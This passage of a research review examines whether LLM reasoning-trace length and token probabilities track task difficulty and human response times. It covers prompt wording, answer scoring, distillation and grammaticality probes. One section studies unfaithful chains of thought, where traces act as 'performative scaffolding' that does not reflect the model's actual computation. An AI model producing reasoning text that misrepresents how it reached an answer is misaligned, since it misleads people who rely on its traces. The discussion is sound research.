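Asking the model to reason concisely and give priority to an early usable answer worked better. In tests by Carlon and colleagues, this instruction reduced the median trace on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy still improved by 2.7 points when neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the stopping point. By 2,048 tokens, there was no clear benefit.

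Even an expression of impatience can shorten a response. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six models 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". Adding the sentence shortened responses by an average of 10.6% for commonsense questions, 8.4% for school mathematics and 5.5% for GPQA Diamond. Accuracy was about the same on the first two sets, and five of the six models did better on the third.

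These figures allow a crude check on whether trace length still tracks difficulty when the wording changes. Under time pressure, the average response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B fell from 793 to 695 tokens on the commonsense questions and from 6,847 to 6,332 on GPQA Diamond. The large difference between the two sets remained, with the science questions taking 8.6 times as many tokens as the commonsense ones without the time pressure and 9.1 times as many with it. An average over hundreds of questions can't show whether individual questions kept their order, which matters when comparing two problems.

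Models have the kind of knowledge that a tacit-knowledge explanation requires. Wang and colleagues also showed the six models pairs of conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. Without a hint about timing, the models answered correctly for between 67% and 92% of the pairs, mostly citing the length of the text. But their reaction to impatience may not involve any knowledge of time. People who ask for a quick answer usually want a short one, and a model could learn this connection from text alone.

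In a third experiment, models moved through a grid to find a bomb, and each token of reasoning used up time on a simulated clock, at a rate such as 5 seconds per 500 tokens. QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out, but didn't do so in a version of the game without a clock. Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed, perhaps because it wrote little to begin with. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's traces wrote less after its first move with or without a clock, so a researcher who ran only the timed version could have mistaken this for a response to time pressure.

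None of these experiments fully tests penetrability. Carlon and colleagues measured how trace length changed with the announced limit, but not how much longer the traces were for hard problems than for easy ones under each limit.

### The effect of training

Training can change the length of traces much more than an announced limit or an impatient user does. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* compared related versions of a model for answering medical questions. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, had left them with median answer lengths from about 700 to 4,000 tokens. Versions with longer answers weren't consistently more accurate. For example, two versions with medians of 2,435 and 3,700 tokens both got 41.67% right.

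These differences are in typical length, so they don't show whether training also determines which problems get the longest traces. Evidence on that comes from distillation, which trains one model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher). *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models. The teachers had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and their trace lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with human difficulty. Their students still wrote long traces, but the correlation was only 0.34, lower than it had been for the same models before distillation.

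This is evidence against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation, that models acquire the human pattern by copying demonstrations that are longer for harder problems. The students' teachers supplied such demonstrations, so the students should have reproduced the pattern well. Instead, they seem to have learned to write long traces without learning when to write them.

Hu and colleagues infer that the human-like pattern emerges from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and receives rewards for good attempts. Reinforcement learning can't fully explain the pattern, since the students had a higher correlation before distillation than after it. It could also teach a model to write at length about any problem that resembles those on which long attempts earned rewards. The length would then reflect how much work training had associated with similar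 problems.

The best way to separate expected work from actual work is to use problems where the work can be calculated exactly. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod (2025) did this with mazes, training transformers from scratch to write out the operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, uses to solve them. On mazes unlike those in training, trace length was only loosely related to the number of operations A* needed. The two correlated in only a few cases, on mazes close to the training examples, which suggests that the models were approximately recalling traces of the right length.

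Palod's result is a serious reason to worry about imitation, but the models were small and had learned only from worked examples. It therefore fits well with the distillation result and doesn't show what reinforcement learning does. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found a much closer match with task demands in larger reasoning models. When they solved logic problems, the length of their text rose linearly with both the number of variables and the number of trials. The text was also necessary, since models that had to answer directly soon fell to around chance as the problems grew. However, the linear rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because more variables and trials give a model more material to go through, and going through it item by item would produce a linear rise whatever the logic.

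Other work indicates that trace length follows only some kinds of complexity. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, 2025) used tasks equivalent to running a simple machine that moves from one state to another. Each task had a trace length that gave the best chance of a correct answer. This length increased with the number of moves the machine had to make, but not with the number of states it could be in.

If trace length mainly reflects the number of successive steps, it should predict human response times poorly when people are slow for other reasons. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) examined such a case with 50 invented words that look like plausible English. How people process a pseudoword depends on how its parts resemble real words, which involves little deliberate reasoning. The number of tokens that reasoning models used didn't generally match people's response times, even when the researchers averaged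 three runs and tried several prompts.

### When the text is unfaithful

In a letter to PNAS, Hu raised a separate objection that a trace's text may be "performative scaffolding", which helps the model generate the tokens that follow but doesn't faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to account for the effort of human thinking, and that people's descriptions of their own reasoning are often wrong too.

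People use a similar argument to defend applying words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" to AI systems. In a statistics blog post, *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, Jessica (2026) describes the argument that if people can't fully report how they reason, expecting complete faithfulness from a model holds it to a higher standard than people.

The reply is right that length can be informative when the text isn't. Sternberg's participants didn't report searching the whole list after finding a match, but their response times suggested that they had searched it. The comparison with people fails, though, because Sternberg's participants answered by pressing a button, so their response times didn't depend on what they would later say about the task. The length of a trace is the length of its text, so any padding in the text adds to the token count.

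Much of a reasoning trace may be padding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open-weight reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Researchers could cut half the steps with little loss of accuracy. The article also covers a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of written reasoning. That result partly supports both sides, because a row of dots can't describe how a model solved a problem, but its length still determines how much computation the model can do before answering.

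The dots helped, but the random tokens in Ballon and colleagues' experiment did not, probably because a model has to learn to use meaningless tokens and the models in that experiment had learned to use meaningful ones. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative results from small open models may not apply to the latest commercial systems, whose full traces outsiders can't see.

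Hu and Wang think their arithmetic results limit how performative the traces can be. If the text were only scaffolding, its length should depend only on crude features such as the length of the question. It would then be harder to explain why sums with a carry produced longer traces when written in digits but not in words. But this argument relies heavily on gpt-oss-120b, because the effect was unclear in the smaller model.

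A trace that seems unfaithful may also just be incomplete. In a common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that many traces that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. They argue that a trace inevitably leaves things out because it compresses computation from across the network into a single sequence of text. With larger token budgets, models mentioned the hints much more often. A longer trace may therefore contain more reasoning, or it may only put into words more of what was already influencing the answer.

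## How the wording of a question changes token probabilities

A model computes token probabilities even for a one-word answer, whereas researchers can measure trace length only when the model writes a trace. A researcher with access to those probabilities can see how strongly the model favours one answer over another, without relying on any text about its reasoning. But measuring this preference takes several steps, and framing can affect the result at each one.

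### Scoring an answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats a statement as true. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Write a prompt. It contains the statement, a question such as "Is this true?" and usually an instruction about how to answer. With a chat model, software also adds markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. All of this is context, so any of it can change the probabilities.
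2. Choose the strings that count as answers. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, and a researcher who scores only one of them misses the probability on the others. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of tokenising the space before the answer letter in multiple-choice tests. According to Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, this detail changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.
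3. Add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each string. If "Not" has a probability of 0.2 and "true" has a probability of 0.5 after it, the total for "Not true" is ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = −2.30. The single token "True", with a probability of 0.15, scores −1.90 and wins. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens so that longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. "Not true" then scores −1.15 and wins instead.
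4. Normalise. The simplest way is to divide each answer's probability by the total for all the permitted answers. Another is to subtract the log-probability that the answer has after a neutral prompt, which corrects for some phrases being common everywhere.
5. Compare the answers, either by taking the one with the highest score or by calculating the log-odds margin.

A likely new word can lower the probability of both answers without changing the margin between them, as in the earlier "So long and thanks for" example. Suppose the logits are 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", and all other tokens have negligible probability. The researcher then asks the same question in a chat format, where the model often begins with a word like "Sure", which has a logit of 4.

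| | Plain prompt | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Probability of "No" | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "Sure" | about 0 | 0.84 |
| "Yes" as a share of the two answers | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Log-odds margin | 1 | 1 |

The surprisal of "Yes" rises from 0.31 to 2.17, although the model's preference between the two answers is the same. The margin between the two logits stays at 1 only because the example assumes that the chat format changes neither.

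### When the permitted answers have almost no probability

The "Sure" in the example is harmless because the model is still going to answer the question. In a real case that Guo and colleagues studied, the model was about to answer a different question. Their prompt contained a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on the same passage. The multiple-choice question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then had the model estimate how many out of 100 readers would get that question right if they saw only the note, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

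In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1, while the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When allowed to continue freely, the model wrote "A" and then "50", so it had answered the quoted question before making its forecast.

Normalising these five tiny probabilities produces an ordinary-looking forecast, but across three Qwen3 models the forecasts were no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.49. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the next token. This technique, called prefilling, raised the AUC to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly higher squared error than a forecast of 50% every time.

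Comparing the probabilities of two answers can still be useful when both are low. The software package lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by asking whether a proposed answer is correct and measuring the probability of "True". On general-knowledge questions, "True" and "False" together typically received less than one ten-millionth of the Qwen3 models' probability. The raw probability of "True" had an AUC of 0.47, but normalising it against "False" at the same position raised this to 0.86. In the forecasting task, by contrast, normalisation only hid the failure. A low total is a warning sign, and researchers need items with known answers to find out whether the comparison is still informative.

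A high total probability can mislead too. In another test, adding a space before each of five permitted ratings raised their total probability under Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. All five ratings then began with the same space token, so scoring the first token couldn't distinguish between them.

### When the margin itself moves

Changing only the order of the answers in a question can change which one a model favours. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and measured the margin between the two answers. The base version of OLMo 2 (before any instruction tuning) favoured "AI" for 89% of short chat messages when the question named the options in one order, and for none of them in the other order. A new opening word couldn't have caused this, because the margin changed sign.

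Asking a question in both orders makes it possible to separate the effect of order from the model's preference. Suppose that "Yes or No?" gives logits of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", as before, while "No or Yes?" gives 1.2 for "Yes" and 1.8 for "No". The margins for "Yes" are +1 and −0.6. Their average, +0.2, is the estimated preference for "Yes", and half the difference between them, 0.8, is the estimated effect of being listed first. A researcher who used only one order would either greatly overestimate the preference for "Yes" or conclude that the model prefers "No". Laubrock averaged every margin over both orders for this reason.

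Other wordings should move the margin because they contain relevant information. Laubrock added a sentence stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's margin would shift by ln 16 = 2.77 for every text. The base models' margins shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six models' margins shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93.

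The margin is cognitively penetrable here, in Pylyshyn's sense, because it moves in the direction that the new information justifies. The size of the shift is harder to justify, because for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B it was 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first and 5.61 when it gave the human share first, although both sentences contain the same information.

### Direct measurement and metalinguistic prompts

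Direct measurement can test some of what a model has learned about language without asking it a question. To find out whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". A metalinguistic prompt instead shows the model the same fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities with both methods.

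In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared direct measurement with three metalinguistic prompts. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In the first of four tasks, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of recent news articles. In the second, they chose between a plausible and an implausible ending for 395 sentences, such as whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. The other two tasks tested grammar with 735 pairs of sentences.

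Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly all cases. The less a prompt or task resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure under a metalinguistic prompt doesn't prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge, since it may have failed to report it. They compared this to the distinction linguists make between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike a person, it can't correct a slip by taking more time.

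The advantage in the first task is unsurprising because the models were originally trained to predict the next word, or to do something close to it. The second task is better evidence because its right answers don't depend on the model. A later reanalysis, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Llama-2-70B gave the right response a higher log-probability than the wrong one on every item, although earlier yes/no judgements had suggested much poorer comprehension.

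However, giving a model a sentence with no context, as direct measurement does, is also a choice about presentation, and it may not best reveal what the model has learned. In a preliminary test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence 60% of the time by direct measurement and about 80% with metalinguistic prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that the prompts helped because they put some Chinese text before the sentence, as OpenAI had optimised the model for English.

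### Task demands

Young children may fail a test because they didn't understand the question or couldn't hold all of it in memory. Developmental psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that such demands would hurt weak models more than strong ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

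Researchers compared direct measurement with metalinguistic prompts for word prediction and grammar. They also compared forced choice, which uses the probabilities of listed answers, with production, in which the model writes its own answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2, the wrong answer on the list has 0.05 and some unlisted answer has 0.4, the model passes the forced-choice test but will probably fail the production test.

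The gap between the easier and harder formats shrank significantly as models got larger in three of the four areas: word prediction (p = 0.005), number-pattern puzzles (p = 0.009) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046). The exception was a set of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the larger models gave a much higher probability to the intuitive answer, $3. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of OLMo 7B saved during its training. On word prediction and number patterns, the easier format revealed the model's ability earlier in training.

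Part of the result for number patterns could come from guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes pick it from a list but will almost never write it unprompted, while a model that knows every answer will do equally well in both formats. The gap between formats would therefore shrink as models improve, even if writing an answer made no extra demands on them. Guessing can't explain the results for word prediction, which compare log-probabilities, or for grammar, where a guess is right 50% of the time in both formats. These results are better evidence that small models know things they can't report when asked.

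### First tokens and written answers

Most multiple-choice benchmarks give the model a question, then measure the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) tested whether the letter with the highest probability matched the answer the model then wrote. The study gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. A separate model, which agreed with human labels 99% of the time, identified the option chosen in each written answer.

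The mismatch was often large, though for Llama 2 it fell from 66.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% in the 70-billion one. Many mismatches came from refusals, since a model that is about to refuse still gives one letter a higher probability than the others. Telling the model to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it. Adding an example of the answer format increased it for most models. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

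On MMLU, a test with correct answers, the first-token method underestimated the models with the most mismatches:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

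Even a first token that looks like an answer may not be one. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the scoring software would record as A. Prefilling the start of the reply, as Guo and colleagues did, can make the answer letter the natural next token.

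*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found an even larger gap for Google's Gemma 7B, which got 50.8% of MMLU questions right in writing and 30.2% by first token. Gemma usually began with the word "Answer", so the letter came at the third token. Reading the probabilities there made the results only slightly more consistent. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers introduced typos or shuffled the options, except for Mistral 7B, which already had few mismatches. This kind of consistency means less for the opinion questions in the earlier study, because a model that refuses every question is also perfectly consistent.

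These results don't necessarily contradict Hu and Levy's preference for probabilities over prompting, because they compared the probabilities of the sentences or continuations they were interested in. First-token scoring depends on whether the model processes a question correctly and then produces the answer in one particular position.

Sampling can also make a model's written answer differ from its most probable one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.73, software that takes the more probable answer will always record "Yes", but a model that samples at a temperature of 1 will write something else 27% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses this formally for tests of whether models use the right pronouns for people. Sampling causes fewer disagreements when the most probable token has a higher probability.

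### What instruction tuning changes

Before instruction tuning, a model's probability for "Yes" after a question estimates how likely a text containing that question is to continue with "Yes". Many kinds of text could contain it, including an exam paper that continues with another question. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good replies, and often then rewards it for replies that people prefer. After this training, the probability mainly reflects how likely the assistant is to write "Yes" at that point in its reply, which depends on style and policy as well as on what the assistant treats as true.

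A very high token probability can therefore have little to do with confidence in the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million. When the researchers forced the model to begin with less likely tokens, it solved nearly as many problems. The base model spread its probability more widely, but its accuracy fell when it began with less likely tokens.

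Post-training also changes the scale of the margin. In Laubrock's experiments, the margins for texts of the same type had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training. A margin of 1 would be unusual for any of the base models but not for some of the post-trained ones. The larger scale accounts for much of the models' apparent overreaction to the stated base rate. Measured in these standard deviations, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 before post-training and 2.0 to 5.3 after it, a much smaller increase than in the raw margins.

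Outside researchers can't check this on commercial models that withhold token probabilities, and partial access may not be enough. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI provided probabilities for only GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, a list that can leave out a permitted answer if the model is about to write something else.

### Rewording the same question

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why prompts with the same meaning produce different probabilities. They treated the model as a function of its internal vectors. If two prompts lead to the vectors h₀ and h₁ at some layer, the change in an answer's log-probability is approximately the gradient (how steeply the log-probability changes as the vector changes) multiplied by the difference between the vectors. This gives an approximate upper limit:

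|change in log-probability| ≤ length of the gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

With a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 70, the limit would be 3.5, so the probability could change by a factor of up to about 33.

Liu and Chu found that the vectors for reworded prompts move apart through the layers of a language model, whereas in image classifiers, pictures of the same kind of object tend to move closer together over many of the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Typos separated the vectors most, probably because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Changes to spacing and punctuation separated them less, and paraphrases least.

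A high limit only shows that a large change is possible. Better evidence is that, within each family of models, those with higher average limits also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The 11 models were mostly old and had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for current large models.

Liu and Chu also combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. However, logits are a poor measure of how much the template affects the model's choice between answers. A template that added 3 to the logit of every token, for example, would leave all the probabilities and margins unchanged. Measuring the effect on the model's choice would require repeating the analysis on margins.

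Laubrock's study made 18 comparisons between base and post-trained models, using three sets of texts, and repeated them all with two reworded versions of the prompt. On average, the post-trained models' margins were worse at separating AI texts from human ones, whichever version was used. But only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three versions. A researcher with one model, one set of texts and one prompt could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

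Token probabilities can vary even when the wording of a question stays the same. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT to grade the same piece of research from 1 to 4. One run gave 90% to a grade of 3 and 10% to a grade of 4, and another gave 82% and 18%, so the margin between the two log probabilities fell from 2.2 to 1.5. Slight differences in the formatting of those two replies may explain some of the change, but the probabilities sometimes differed even when the replies were identical. Researchers should therefore measure how much the margin varies under the old wording before attributing a shift of half a unit to new wording.

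### Log-odds margins and human response times

People tend to answer faster when they are more confident, so a model's margin, the difference in log-probability between its top answer and its second choice, might be a counterpart to human response time that needs no reasoning trace. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested this with five models, including Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. They corrected the margin for how likely each answer was in a neutral context.

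The easiest of the three tasks was to say what follows if, for example, puddles are bigger than seas. The second was to judge whether the conclusion of a syllogism followed from its premises. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule. People reason less accurately when logic and belief conflict, so the researchers varied whether the content fitted common beliefs, and they found the same tendency in the models.

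On the first two tasks, the models had smaller margins on problems that took people longer. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the type of content and whether the model was right, so the margin reflected differences between individual problems as well as the broad difference between believable and unbelievable ones. But the relationship was weak, since the test statistics (t = −3.39 with 655 degrees of freedom, and t = −2.03 with 353) correspond very roughly to correlations of −0.13 and −0.11. Noise in the human data probably weakened these correlations, because each participant answered only one problem per task, so the average time for each problem came from just a few people.

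The Wason task showed no significant relationship, possibly because response time meant something different there. People who took longer were more accurate, and the slowest 15%, who spent over 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules. They probably spent the extra time thinking productively as well as hesitating. A margin from a single forward pass can indicate that two answers are close, but the pass has no equivalent of working on a problem for another minute and getting it right.

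These results support using the margin as a weak predictor of which problems will slow people down, at least on tasks like the first two. They don't show that the model computes more when the margin is small, since it runs through the same layers whatever the margin. They also don't explain why problems that slow people down tend to produce small margins. Unusual words, for instance, could slow people's reading and shrink the model's margin even if people and the model don't reason in similar ways.

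The scoring method also matters. Lampinen and colleagues did not use the correction for neutral contexts when choosing the models' answers on the easiest task, because it would have removed the bias towards believable statements that they wanted to measure. Their main findings about accuracy held when the instructions and scoring changed, but some of the models' specific errors on the Wason task did not. Treating the margin as a stable counterpart of response time would require showing that the same problems keep the smallest margins when the wording and the order of the answers change.

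## What token probabilities show once wording is controlled

To find a stable property of a model in its token probabilities, researchers have to separate that property's effect from everything else that affects the probabilities. The most developed method is for grammar, where researchers compare the probabilities of almost identical sentences. Researchers who study whether models have beliefs face the same problem, but they mostly don't use token probabilities. They have models state a probability or make a decision.

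### Why researchers compare near-identical sentences

A grammatical sentence can be very improbable. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is well formed, although hardly anyone had a reason to say it. A model that gives it a low probability isn't making a mistake about grammar.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal argument for why probabilities can still be informative. They assume that a writer starts with a message and then expresses it either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over all possible messages m:

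P(s) = Σ P(m) × [P(correct | m) × P(s | m, correct) + P(error | m) × P(s | m, error)]

Take the sentence "The moon emerges" and the ungrammatical string "The moon emerge". In slightly simplified form, the derivation goes like this:

1. Each message has exactly one correct wording. (Two ways of saying the same thing count as two messages.) For a grammatical sentence, P(s | m, correct) is therefore 1 for its own message and 0 for every other.
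2. Errors are rare and have about the same probability, ε, for every message. The probability of the grammatical sentence is then about (1 − ε) × P(m), which is close to P(m). Someone could also write "The moon emerges" by mistake when they meant several moons, but this adds very little.
3. An ungrammatical string s′ can only come from an error. If there are K equally likely errors that a writer could make, P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m), where m is the message the writer probably intended.
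4. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log K − log ε. The probability of the message has cancelled.

Suppose that 1% of messages contain an error and that there are 100 possible errors. If "The moon emerges" has a probability of 10⁻⁹, "The moon emerge" has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. The grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, a log-odds margin of 9.2. But an ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical sentence that conveys a different message. People rarely write about several moons, so "The moons emerge" might have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴, a tenth that of "The moon emerge". GPT-2 does give "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than "The moon emerge".

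The cancellation works only if both strings suggest the same message. Hu and colleagues give "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" as a bad pair, because a model could prefer the ungrammatical string simply because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". The argument also assumes the sentence isn't a likely typo for a much more common one. "Please pass the slat" is grammatical, but most of its probability presumably comes from people who meant "salt".

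Hu and colleagues tested the argument on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using token probabilities from two models for each language. As the argument predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as their meanings diverged. The difference in log-probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences. This second correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly so in Chinese.

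The argument also predicts that probability may separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in pairs, because messages vary widely in probability. The English models, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, probability separated the two kinds with an AUC of at most 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5), even after they corrected for length and word frequency. The derivation shows that this overlap isn't good evidence that models fail to distinguish grammar from likelihood, although critics had treated it as such. A model that had learned little grammar would also produce an overlap, so the positive evidence that models make the distinction comes from the pairs.

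### What else raises surprisal

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) agree that ungrammatical sentences have higher surprisal than their grammatical partners, but object that many other things raise it too. In their analogy, you can infer from a diner's look of disgust that a dish is too salty only if nothing else could be wrong with it.

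The researchers measured token probabilities from eight open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", had four variants with different endings. They reasoned that if probability were a good proxy for grammaticality, the ungrammatical ending should raise surprisal the most. The table gives the averages over all 50 sentences, adjusted for the length and frequency of the final words.

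| Example ending | Type | Surprisal compared with the ungrammatical endings (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | Ordinary but less common | More than 7.8 lower |
| water cold | Ungrammatical | n/a |
| cold tears | Grammatical but pragmatically odd | From 0.2 lower to 2.3 higher |
| cold laptops | Grammatical but semantically odd | 2.3 to 4.7 higher |

The semantically odd endings had significantly higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models. The pragmatically odd endings didn't differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and had higher surprisal in the eighth.

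These results are compatible with the argument for minimal pairs. Changing "cold water" to "water cold" keeps the message but introduces an error, which in the notation above lowers the log-probability by log K − log ε. Changing "cold water" to "cold laptops" keeps the grammar but replaces the message with a much less likely one, which lowers the log-probability by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two messages. The derivation does not determine which drop should be larger.

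The experiment does refute the stronger claim that a jump in surprisal identifies an ungrammatical sentence. To interpret the jump that way, a researcher must already know that the two sentences differ in grammar and in little else. Leivada and colleagues point out that other researchers have used the same kind of comparison to test knowledge of events, with pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The two kinds of study produce similar-looking numbers, so what the numbers measure depends only on how the pairs were designed.

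The experiment used only one kind of grammatical error, an adjective placed after its noun. That order is normal in Spanish and several other languages, so models trained on many languages may have assigned it a higher probability. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

They also argue that a model might give "water cold" a low probability just because it has rarely encountered such sequences, without having learned a rule. This objection is harder to answer with probabilities alone. Comparing two well-matched strings removes the effect of the message on their probabilities, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the remaining difference.

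### Grammar in the internal vectors

Two studies from 2026 used linear probes to look for grammaticality in the models' internal vectors and compared the results with string probability. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained their probes on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies they had damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five words in a row. The probes read the vector at the last token of each sentence in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written to illustrate specific errors, such as "The cats licked itself".

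On BLiMP, a large set of such sentences in English, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for string probability. In matched pairs, the probes identified the grammatical sentence 80% to 88% of the time, versus 75% to 80% for probability. But probability was slightly better for some kinds of error, including mismatched reflexives like "itself" in the example.

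Probes might succeed because they detect bad sentences in general. To test this, Wang and colleagues tried them on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible, such as an actor winning a battle rather than an award. The probes did worse than string probability on these pairs, which suggests that they are not simply a better measure of overall sentence quality.

The grammaticality probe's scores correlated only weakly with log-probability on BLiMP, at 0.23 to 0.31. Another simple probe on the same vectors accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation in the sentences' average log-probability, so the vectors also contained a good deal of information about probability. Adding log-probability to the grammaticality probe didn't consistently improve it. The vectors therefore seem to contain information about grammar that string probability mixes with other factors.

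In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tried to separate grammaticality from probability directly. They used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference as the direction of grammaticality. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its vector lies on the grammatical side.

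In the critical experiment, the probe was built from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, taken from the bottom and top fifths of the probability range. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to associate low probability with grammaticality, and so would have failed on ordinary test sentences. Instead, the largest drop in a model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. That drop matters a little, because even in the strongest models the probes were right only about two-thirds of the time in English, where guessing would be right half the time. But it is far too small for the probes to have relied mainly on probability.

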